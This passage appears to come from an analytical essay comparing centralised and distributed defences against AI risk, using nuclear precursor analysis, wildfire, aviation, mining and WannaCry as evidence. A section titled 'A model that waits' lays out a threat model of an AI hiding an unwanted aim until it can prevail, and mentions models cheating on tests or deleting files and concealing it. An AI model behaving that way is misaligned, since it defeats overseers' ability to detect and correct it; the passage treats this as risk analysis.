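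NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency estimates the probability that an event at a nuclear plant would have ended in core damage. For each plant, the NRC has a model that lists the sequences of failures that could end in core damage. Every pump, generator and operator action in the model has a probability of failing. After a real event, an analyst sets that probability to one for whatever failed, generally leaves the others unchanged, and uses the model to calculate the probability of core damage. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

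A storm in Iowa shows how the calculation works. On 10 August 2020, winds that probably exceeded 100 miles an hour damaged all six lines supplying outside power to the Duane Arnold plant. The reactor shut down as designed but still needed cooling, which now depended on two diesel generators. Both worked, though debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply and operators bypassed it. Outside power returned about 25 hours after it failed.

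NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) gives the analysis. The most likely route to core damage had four steps:

1. The plant loses outside power. This had happened, so the analyst set its probability to 1.
2. Both diesel generators fail.
3. Both high-pressure cooling systems, which can run without the generators, fail too.
4. Operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. The storm had made this impossible from outside, so the analyst treated the failure as certain.

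The probability of the whole route was therefore roughly the probability of step 2 times the probability of step 3 given step 2, or 0.00023. That was about 35 per cent of the total. Adding the other routes gave an average estimate of 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250, with an uncertainty range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500.

Unlike an injury count, the analysis also showed which defences had mattered and where the plant was weak. Without the plant's portable backup equipment, the estimate would have been about ten times higher. The plant was especially vulnerable to a loss of power because it had only two emergency generators and no second reactor on the site to supply electricity.

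Most small failures matter very little by this measure. Plants sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024, and a first reading eliminated 141 of them (Hunter 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, the storm at Duane Arnold and another loss of outside power, carried about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Someone who only counted precursors would have missed almost all of that difference.

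The NRC's list of past events includes a valve failure that should have been a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after that failure, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Relief valves stuck open again at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986. All three of the other events began with the same steps as the accident but stopped before the core melted.

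This method works only for routes to disaster that somebody has already thought of. The highest figure on the NRC's list, 4 in 10, is for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started by using a candle to look for air leaks. As of 2024, most of the NRC's plant models still left out fires inside the plant, so analysts had to estimate that risk separately. The programme also leaves out security events. Reactor operators can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but such records are less useful for predicting what a thief will do, because a thief who finds one door locked will try another. A defender using this method for AI would have to guess most of the probabilities.

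### Does preventing small failures make large ones worse?

Preventing small failures might be a mistake if they warn of large ones. Advocates of resilience often cite forest fires to argue this. Fires, power cuts and earthquakes show that whether prevention is a mistake depends on what the small failures do to the system.

Small failures can remove what would make a later failure large. In many dry forests, frequent low fires used to clear away fallen branches and young trees. When crews put out those fires, the branches and young trees build up, and the next fire that crews fail to contain has more to burn.

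But putting out fires can raise the average severity of those that still burn, even if no extra fuel builds up. Suppose that ten fires of equal size start each year. Eight burn in mild weather and kill 20 per cent of the trees in their path, and two burn in hot, dry wind and kill 80 per cent. On average, the fires kill 32 per cent. If crews put out only the eight mild-weather fires, the average rises to 80 per cent, although no fire has become worse and the total number of trees killed has halved.

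Kreider, Higuera, Parks and colleagues called this the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They simulated thousands of fires with and without suppression, and varied fuel accumulation and climate change separately. Burned area grew three to five times as fast over time with suppression as without it. Suppression also raised average severity by as much as a century of fuel accumulation or climate change did. Over a human lifetime, the bias had a larger effect than either fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

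These results come from a simulation, and faster growth does not necessarily mean that more forest burns, because suppression starts from a smaller burned area. But they show why a rise in the average severity of failures is poor evidence that prevention has backfired. If a central control regime stopped all the amateur attackers and none of the expert ones, the average successful attack would be more serious even though there were fewer attacks.

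Electricity grids give a stronger reason to worry. In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems*, Carreras, Lynch, Dobson and Newman (2003) tested several ways of reducing blackouts in their computer model of a grid. In the model, demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. When a line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. In some cases, measures that made small blackouts rarer made large ones more frequent.

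In the model, small blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen the grid. If operators become good at coping with a few overloaded lines, customers have fewer small blackouts, but engineers strengthen fewer lines while demand keeps growing. The whole grid then runs closer to its limits, and an overload that operators cannot contain spreads further. The model does not prove that real operators have caused this, and a company that strengthened its lines before they failed could avoid it.

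Earthquakes are the counterexample, because small ones release far too little energy to prevent large ones. Each whole step in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 8 earthquake releases about a thousand times as much as a magnitude 6. Worldwide, there are only about a hundred magnitude 6 earthquakes for each magnitude 8, so together they release about a tenth of the energy of the large one.

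Because the ratio of small earthquakes to large ones is fairly regular, seismologists can use the small ones in a region to estimate how often larger ones will occur there. They can do this because they have records of earthquakes of every size, including very large ones. Nobody has such records for AI failures, so counting the small ones does not give a similar estimate of how often large ones will occur.

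Preventing small failures can also deprive people of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who mostly watch an automatic process lose the skills they need when it breaks down. Hospital staff who have had to work on paper during a few brief network failures will probably cope better with a long one. Staff at a hospital that has never lost its network could get some of the same practice from drills.

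Finally, preventing a failure can destroy information about it if nobody records what happened. If a mail filter deletes a fraudulent email but keeps a copy, the defenders still learn what the attacker tried. If a program restarts itself after every crash and records nothing, a serious fault can stay hidden for years. The storm at Duane Arnold caused no release of radiation, but the NRC still learned from it because the plant had to report what had happened. The need for information is therefore a reason to record prevented failures, but not to allow more of them.

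For AI, the most important build-up is probably outside the facility. If only the facility's staff can use a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and banks may feel less pressure to replace their old servers, and the flaws will accumulate. If the model's weights then leak, an attacker will find all those flaws at once. This resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's dam. However, a small intrusion does not remove old servers the way a small fire burns up dead branches. As in the model of the grid, a small failure reduces the danger only if people respond by strengthening something, which they could also do without the failure.

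### A test for what small failures can teach

To decide whether a small failure is evidence about a catastrophe, a defender can list the steps the catastrophe would require and mark the ones the small failure completed. The defender can then check whether the correction for the small failure would also have stopped the catastrophe.

| Relation between the failures | Example | What the correction does |
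|---|---|---|
| Same path, fewer steps completed | A relief valve sticks open, and operators close off the leak in time | Blocks a step on the way to the disaster |
| Same mechanism, different path | A stolen password lets one intruder read a clinic's email and another enter a laboratory that stores a model | Helps if people correct the weakness in both places |
| Same label only | A sprained ankle and a refinery explosion are both safety incidents | Has no effect on the disaster |

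A small failure gives the best evidence about a disaster when it follows the same path, because it also tests the remaining defences. At Duane Arnold, the generators started and the operators found the clogged strainer in time. A failure that shares only a mechanism with the disaster gives evidence about one weakness but not about what would have happened after it, and incidents that share only a label give no evidence, however many people collect.

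Blocking a step also helps less if there is an easy way around it. Unlike a mechanical fault, a deliberate attacker can look for another route. A thief who can no longer steal a password, for example, may bribe an employee. Defenders should therefore check whether a correction closes the only practical route or just the most convenient one.

Transfer is the share of catastrophic failure modes that smaller failures reveal early enough for people to correct them. Suppose an AI catastrophe could happen in ten equally likely ways, and small failures reveal four of them in time. Transfer is then 40 per cent. Even if the thousand organisations correct everything they find, the other six ways remain, so the risk of a catastrophe falls by at most 40 per cent. More intrusions raise this limit only if they reveal more of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

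### A leaked model

Suppose that a thief copies the weights of a model that is not very dangerous. For the theft to lead to a catastrophe, somebody would have to remove the model's safeguards, somebody who wants to do great harm would have to obtain it, the model would have to be capable enough to help, and the remaining defences would have to fail. With invented probabilities, the NRC's method gives

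1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00045,

or about 1 in 2,200. The 1 is there because the theft has already happened, and the 0.01 is the chance that this model is capable enough. For a model that certainly is capable enough, 0.01 becomes 1, and the chance rises to 4.5 per cent. Because the early steps are the same, the theft of the weaker model is a real precursor to the theft of the stronger one. If both are stored in the same way, finding out how the thief got in protects both.

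We learn much less about the later steps from the theft. A weak model cannot help anyone make a plague, so its release does not show whether the defences against plagues would work. Nobody can undo the theft of a dangerous model the way operators restored power at Duane Arnold, because every later attacker can skip the first step once copies are in circulation.

Some leaks do not share even the first step. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The leak showed the danger of sending out copies, but it gave almost no evidence about whether a burglar could steal a model from a facility that never sends any out. A list of incidents would still record both as leaked models.

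### A model that waits

The test also applies to a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to prevail. In a catastrophe, training would give the model an aim its developers do not want, the model would gain enough access or ability to pursue that aim, it would act, and nobody would be able to stop it. The first two steps might leave no trace in its behaviour.

Developers would still see other models misbehave, for example by cheating on a programming test or by deleting a file and trying to hide it. Those incidents might share only a label with the catastrophe, such as deception. They might also share a cause, if the same fault in training produces both clumsy and patient cheating. Correcting that fault would then reduce both. The incidents alone would not show which was true.

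A version of the suppression bias also applies to AI. If developers remove every kind of misbehaviour they notice, the remaining kinds will be hard to notice. The record would then improve, as it did at BP before Texas City, but would be no better a guide to the worst outcome.

The best warning would come from a model that misjudged its chances and acted too early. Its attempt would follow the same path as a disaster without the last step, as the valve failure at Davis-Besse did. If developers found out how the model had acquired its aim and changed that part of its training, the correction might carry over to later models. But if they only penalised the failed attempt, they might produce a model that waits longer before acting.

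## Do organisations learn from their failures?

A small failure can reveal how a disaster might happen, but someone then has to fix the problem. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. Atlantis returned safely, and NASA barely investigated. Three months later, foam broke off Columbia in the same way, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven crew members. After this disaster, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes at NASA.

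The argument from learning assumes that those who suffer failures correct the causes. NASA could have done that after Atlantis, but did so only after the loss of Columbia. Researchers have tried to measure how much organisations learn from failure, using records of rocket launches, surgery, mine accidents and airline accidents.

### Rockets and transplants

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), two management researchers, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches made by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used a statistical model to relate each launch's chance of failure to the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail on a later launch than organisations with a clean record. A year later, organisations still kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 per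 cent of what they had learned from successes.

The size of the failure also mattered, and strategy+business reports that organisations learned poorly from near misses and small failures. This is a problem for distributed defence, whose main attraction is that its failures are small. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advised organisations to analyse small failures anyway, because otherwise they would have to wait for large ones to learn from.

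Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found that the usual method can detect learning where there is none. They generated 1,000 independent random events, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. They then related each outcome to the numbers of past successes and past failures, as many studies do. Past failures appeared to make new failures less likely, and past successes appeared to make new failures more likely.

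The reason is that between one failure and the next, the number of past successes rises while the number of past failures stays the same. Each such stretch ends in a failure by definition, so failures happen when the total of past successes is high, and the model counts this as an effect of success. The ordinary test of statistical significance also does not work on running totals like these, so chance results pass it far more than 5 per cent of the time.

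Bennett and Snyder then applied the usual method to 41,704 liver transplants at American centres. The results indicated that centres learned strongly from patients' deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as strong when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones.

A fairer test used all 111,619 transplants for which the outcome of the previous one at the same centre was known. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1 per cent. Earlier deaths among the previous ten transplants had no clear effect. The researchers concluded that they had no direct evidence of learning from failure.

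Bennett and Snyder's test could have missed some kinds of learning. An average centre took about three months to do ten transplants, which may be too short a time to change a procedure. They also adjusted for the year, which removes any improvement that all centres made together. They did not reanalyse the launch data, and they noted that other studies' adjustments may have reduced the problem. However, the launch study used running totals of successes and failures, so its results are much weaker evidence than they first appear.

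### Whose failures people learn from

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied 6,516 operations performed over ten years by 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to operate on a beating heart instead of stopping it. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital. They allowed for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

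The table shows how the odds of a patient's death changed when a surgeon had one standard deviation more of each kind of experience. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.

| More of this experience | Odds that a patient dies |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own failures | 76 per cent higher |
| The surgeon's own successes | 46 per cent lower |
| Failures of colleagues at the same hospital | 37.5 per cent lower |
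| Successes of colleagues at the same hospital | No clear effect |
| Failures or successes at other hospitals | No clear effect |

KC and colleagues explained the pattern with a theory from psychology. People tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a hard case, which leaves them nothing to correct. They blame other people's failures on what those people did, so they look for the mistake and try to avoid it. The surgeons learned more from their own failures, however, as they accumulated successes and saw colleagues fail.

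The bias that Bennett and Snyder found would make a surgeon's own failures look helpful, so it cannot easily explain why they looked harmful. KC and colleagues found no significant link between a surgeon's earlier failures and the measured risk of later patients, which is evidence against the explanation that surgeons who had lost patients went on to take sicker ones. The benefit from colleagues' failures is less certain because it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

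A newer study, which followed 307 heart surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018, suggests that surgeons learn from their own failures up to a threshold and then stop. According to Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?*, the threshold was higher for surgeons who were seen as better able to learn.

If hospital security teams behave like the surgeons, a team that let an intruder in will blame the nurse who opened the attachment. Others in the hospital may learn from the failure, but the other 999 organisations won't unless somebody tells them about it.

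### The kind of failure

A thousand organisations might have fifty intrusions a year that all begin with the same fraudulent email. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether repeated failures of one kind teach as much as varied ones. They collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They then gave each airline a score for how varied its causes had been over the previous three years, with more weight on recent years. The score for a set of causes was

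−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the causes that fall into category i. It is zero if all the causes are of one kind, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two kinds, and 1.39 if they are split evenly among four.

The airlines in Haunschild and Sullivan's study averaged 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An airline that scored one standard deviation higher for variety in its past accidents and incidents had about 1.66 fewer. After the researchers allowed for this variety, the number of past accidents and incidents no longer had a clear effect.

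An airline executive described how two accidents led his airline to find a shared cause. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. If only one of these had happened, managers could have blamed somebody and stopped there. Because the two accidents were so different, managers looked for something they had in common, and found that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the crew rush.

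Variety in accident causes mainly helped specialist airlines, which had simpler operations. Complex airlines seemed to improve through other airlines' experience and better technology. Size may also explain part of the result, because big airlines have more accidents in total, and so more varied causes, but had far lower accident rates per departure than small ones. Haunschild and Sullivan adjusted for size, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. Bennett and Snyder include this study among those with a suspect method, although its three-year window avoids some of the problems of running totals.

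Severity also affects learning. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) studied 20,864 American coal mines, which had 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. According to BYU, his university, a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7 per cent for a year.

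The 85 per cent must be based on few events. Madsen put the average mine's risk at one fatal accident in 250 years. At that rate, the 938 mines would have seven or eight further fatal accidents in total in the two years after their first. Mines that have fatal accidents are probably bigger and more dangerous than average, so the true number would be higher, but still small.

The 7 per cent figure seems to conflict with Yorio and Moore's finding that mines with more lesser incidents had more deaths the next year. Both could be true if careless mines have more accidents of every kind and each mine becomes a little more careful after each accident.

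### How long lessons last

In the mines Madsen studied, the protection gained from a fatal accident began to fade after two years and was gone after about five. He had expected people to remember for longer. A likely reason is that 37 per cent of workers in the industry leave their jobs each year. If they left at random, only about a tenth of those present at the accident would still be at the mine five years later. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) cites the safety engineer Trevor Kletz's view that organisations have no memory.

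Forgetting limits what the thousand organisations can gain from their own intrusions. If they learn as well as the mines did, each intrusion lowers an organisation's risk by 85 per cent for two years, and the effect then fades steadily to nothing by the end of the fifth. This gives the same benefit as about three years of complete protection. An organisation that had an intrusion every 20 years on average would then have one about every 23, and the total across all the organisations would fall from 50 a year to about 44.

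That total is less than the facility's fifty units of harm a year, but it would fall no further, because by then the organisations would be forgetting as fast as they learn. If they had started at eighty intrusions a year, intrusions would level off at about 65 a year, and the harm would never fall below the facility's.

A fatal accident at one mine also lowered the chance of a fatal accident at every other American mine by 2.5 to 3 per cent. The effect on each mine is small, but with a thousand equally dangerous mines, a 3 per cent reduction at the other 999 would prevent about 35 times as many deaths as an 85 per cent reduction at one. The effect grew stronger three or four years after the accident, which BYU attributes to tighter regulation. If that is right, much of the learning came from inspectors and new rules, which also apply to mines that have had no accident.

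### Commercial aviation

Commercial aviation is the best-known example of an industry that learned from its failures. All eleven large American airlines with figures for both periods had a lower accident rate in 1981–86 than in 1957–60, according to data that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for some of this improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much came from studying accidents.

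An accident in December 1974 led to much of the present American system for learning from small failures. TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn TWA's.

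So United had a near miss, understood it and corrected it, which fully satisfies the third premise, but Flight 514 still crashed.

In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting system and asked NASA to run it. A pilot or controller who makes a mistake can describe it to NASA, which removes the names before passing on what it has learned. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally does not impose a penalty. Pilots have good reason to report near misses that nobody else saw, and NASA has no power to punish them.

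The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has been independent of the FAA since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It cannot impose its recommendations, but the FAA can order every airline to change its equipment or procedures. After Flight 514, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground.

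Haunschild and Sullivan give an example of what can happen without such an order. British Airways recommended a change to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made it when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

Aviation therefore combines many separate operators with a few central bodies. The airlines produce the failures, and each failure usually harms only the people on or near one plane. The central bodies collect the reports, find the causes and impose corrections, including on airlines that have never had the accident. This system supports neither pure central control nor pure decentralisation. The FAA licenses airlines, but it does not hold the aircraft itself or restrict flying to a select few, as a central control regime would with AI. A thousand organisations that each protected themselves and shared nothing would be more like the airlines of 1974 than those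 of today.

Central bodies can also be too slow. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a new automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA told pilots how to respond. Its own analysts estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, the same system caused a second crash, in Ethiopia, which raised the total killed to 346. Every airline flying the aircraft had the same fault in its planes and depended on Boeing and the FAA to remove it.

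### When nothing bad happens

A near miss can make people less careful. In their 2008 experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a project manager who had made poor decisions on a space mission. People thought much better of the manager if the mission had escaped disaster by luck than if it had failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that rovers had come through such weather before were more willing to take the risk, although the earlier rovers had survived by luck.

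Feeling safer after an escape can be reasonable. If a rover survives ten storms, storms probably do not destroy rovers most of the time. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz discussed the ambiguity of such escapes in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). When two planes nearly collide, a manager can conclude that a collision is likely or that the system for avoiding collisions works. They suggested that organisations with few accidents should study each one from many points of view and also examine events that almost happened. That would help the facility, which has few failures of its own, but it would still have to decide what its near misses meant.

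NASA was wrong to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the rockets that lifted the shuttle. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but engineers found damaged ones on several flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that each time they found damage, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and kept flying. Each success seemed to confirm their judgement, and damage that would once have alarmed them became normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

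Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described how NASA claimed a safety factor of three after gas burned a third of the way through an O-ring on one flight. A safety factor measures how much more than its intended load a part can carry without any damage, and this ring was not meant to burn at all. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, but by the rule of three, the 24 flights before the accident were consistent with a risk as high as about 12 per cent per flight.

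The night before the launch in January 1986, forecasters predicted unusual cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, feared that cold rings would not seal and advised against launching. They had noticed that the worst damage to the rings came on the coldest flight, but damage had also occurred on a warm one, so the pattern looked unconvincing. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing seven people.

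Before the Challenger launch, engineers had looked mainly at earlier flights with damaged O-rings. The commission that investigated the accident also examined the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 degrees Fahrenheit (19 Celsius) or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four of the colder flights. The near misses did contain a warning, but seeing it required comparing them with the undamaged flights.

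Aviation itself failed to act on a similar warning before January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB reported 85 occasions near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data. So a system that collects near misses well can still fail if nobody is responsible for finding patterns in them and acting on what they find.

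### Failures that teach and failures that reassure

Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet reviewed the research in *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors* and grouped what learners need under the three headings in the title. A thousand organisations with fifty intrusions a year have plenty of opportunity to learn. Whether they also have the motivation and ability depends a good deal on how the failures end and who investigates them.

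The outcome of an event is a poor guide to how much people could learn from it. The space shuttles Atlantis and Columbia lost foam in the same way, but only Columbia's destruction prompted a serious investigation. Suppose an intruder reaches a hospital's patient records and leaves without taking anything. The hospital will be tempted to count this as a success for its security. It is more likely to learn if it has decided beforehand to count any such breach as a failure, whatever the intruder does next. The NRC's precursor programme does something similar by calculating how close each event came to core damage. An AI developer that stops a misbehaving model in time will also be tempted to count the event as a success.

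Blame discourages people from reporting failures. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said between 2 and 5 per cent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. Madsen, too, wanted mine investigators to spend less effort on punishment and more on finding out what happened. Some punishment may still be necessary, since a bank that can avoid every penalty by reporting its failures has less reason to replace its old servers. Aviation handles this by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, but not those who commit crimes or deliberate violations.

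Small organisations often lack the ability to learn from their failures. A clinic with one computer technician cannot investigate an intrusion the way the NTSB investigates a crash, so it will probably restore its files and carry on. Edmondson and Anita Tucker found that hospitals were not learning from the everyday problems their nurses faced. Horck (2024) reviewed 49 health-care studies in *Interactions between the context of a health-care organisation and failure* and found that organisations do not always learn from failure, even when others encourage them to.

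A correction also has to outlast the people who remember the failure. The device that the FAA required after Flight 514 still warns pilots born long after the crash. A hospital can replace the old server, or set its mail system to block a dangerous kind of attachment for everyone. If it only reminds its nurses to be careful, the hospital will probably be just as easy to break into five years later.

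## Do lessons reach all the defenders before attackers use them?

United Airlines warned only its own pilots about the approach to Dulles, and a TWA crew hit the mountain six weeks after United's near miss. Even a later warning would have helped every other airline, because the danger did not change. In computer security, attackers read the warnings too. When a software company announces a flaw, the other 999 organisations learn what to correct, but attackers can exploit the flaw in any that have not yet corrected it. The argument from learning therefore needs its fourth premise, that corrections spread before attackers exploit the flaws.

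### From one victim to the other 999

Suppose an intruder breaks into one hospital's computers through a flaw in a program that all thousand organisations use. The hospital has to notice the intrusion, and someone has to tell the program's maker. Engineers then have to identify the flaw and write a correction, called a patch, which every organisation has to install. The process can stall at any of these steps.

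Defenders can take weeks just to notice a break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. For spies and for North Koreans working under cover as IT staff, the median was 122 days. In 48 per cent of cases, the first evidence came from somebody outside the organisation.

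Companies may also keep quiet about what they know. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson wrote that the security vendors his Cambridge team dealt with often corrected flaws only when they were forced to, for example by television publicity. One vendor that was notified before publication spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

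Defenders sometimes cannot work out how an intruder got in, because organisations commonly keep their network records for 90 days and some intruders stay for nearly 400. Writing and testing a patch also costs money, and according to data Anderson cites, IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported it. Even when a patch exists, it can crash a system that a hospital cannot do without, so the hospital's technicians may have good reason to wait before installing it.

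A central facility can stall at the same steps, but it has only one site to correct.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking them and demanding a ransom. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), the attackers drew on methods stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. Central Florida Public Media (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, seemed to confirm that the NSA had told the company about the flaw only after the theft.

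Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the WannaCry attack. NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's health service, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospital trusts to install it, but some trusts still had not done so when the attack began.

*Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how the WannaCry attack affected England's health service. WannaCry locked staff at 34 of the 236 trusts out of their devices, disrupted at least 46 more trusts, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Some of the 46 had shut down their own systems because no central advice reached them in time. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. No trust reported harm to patients. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher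 triggered a switch in the program that stopped it from locking more devices.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5 per cent of the health service's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some of these were MRI scanners that only the supplier could update. Trusts could have protected themselves by managing their firewalls properly, whether or not they had installed the patch.

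The government had no formal way to find out which trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before WannaCry, and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix the problems. An earlier attack did not guarantee that a trust would be ready for the next one. A ransom attack in October 2016 had made the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust cancel 2,800 appointments, and WannaCry infected it seven months later.

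WannaCry is evidence against both arrangements. The NSA held a dangerous capability centrally, and one theft from it exposed computers all over the world. Its secrecy had also kept Microsoft from starting on a patch. In remarks quoted by Silicon UK, Smith complained that methods in government hands had "repeatedly" leaked and caused widespread damage. A central control regime could avoid part of this problem by reporting every flaw it found, but then it would have to stop using those flaws itself.

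Leaving defence to individual trusts also failed, although they had an accurate warning and a free patch. The national systems that NHS Digital managed itself, including the email service, were not infected. They may have been less exposed, so this is weak evidence for central management. But on the day of the attack, officials told every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired the damage, a kind of check that had been missing for the previous 59 days.

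### The race in 2025 and 2026

Attackers now start using flaws much earlier. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's estimates of the average time between a patch and the first attack that uses the flaw. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports figures for the defenders from Verizon's yearly study of breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. Abbasi (2026) gives further figures in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data. In the table, a listed flaw is one on the American government's list of flaws that attackers have already used.

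| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018) | 7 days before the patch (estimate) | Help Net Security |
| Median time to patch a listed flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days | CyberScoop |
| Share of listed flaws fully patched | 38 per cent (2024) | 26 per cent | CyberScoop |
| Share of cases still open four weeks after listing | 27 per cent (2024) | 35 per cent | Abbasi |

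A negative time means that, on average, attackers were using a flaw before the patch existed. Even installing the patch immediately would not have saved the first victims, but it still protects those whom attackers have not reached. The pattern seems to have continued in 2026, when 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

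Estimates of patching time depend heavily on what people count. Qualys puts the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it at nine days. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The longer estimates probably matter more, since an intruder needs only one unpatched machine.

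The organisations in Abbasi's data do not seem to have become lazier, since they closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but over four years the number of cases had grown from 69 million to 527 million. Qualys sells tools for this work and recommends automating it, so its conclusion that human effort has reached a limit deserves some caution. But its data point to a gap in the argument from learning, which is that fifty failures a year are worth more than ten only if the organisations have enough staff to make the extra corrections.

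An organisation that could predict which flaws attackers would use could patch those first and leave most of the others for later. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that attackers used 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but under 1 per cent of the flaws disclosed. Some organisations try to patch the likely targets first, and in 2025 they patched 64 million cases before the flaws reached the government's list. That was 30 per cent more than in 2024, but a smaller share of the total.

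### Anderson's equivalence result

Programmers argued for years about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. Anderson showed that it helps both equally under the standard assumptions about reliability growth.

He starts where the N/(et) bound does: after t hours of testing, a fault that causes failures at rate L contributes L × e^(−Lt) to the failure rate on average. Large programs tend to have a few faults that cause failures often and many that cause them rarely. If the number of faults at each rate is proportional to 1/L, the L cancels, and adding up all the faults gives

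K × ∫ e^(−Lt) dL = K/t,

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Ten times as much testing makes failures ten times rarer.

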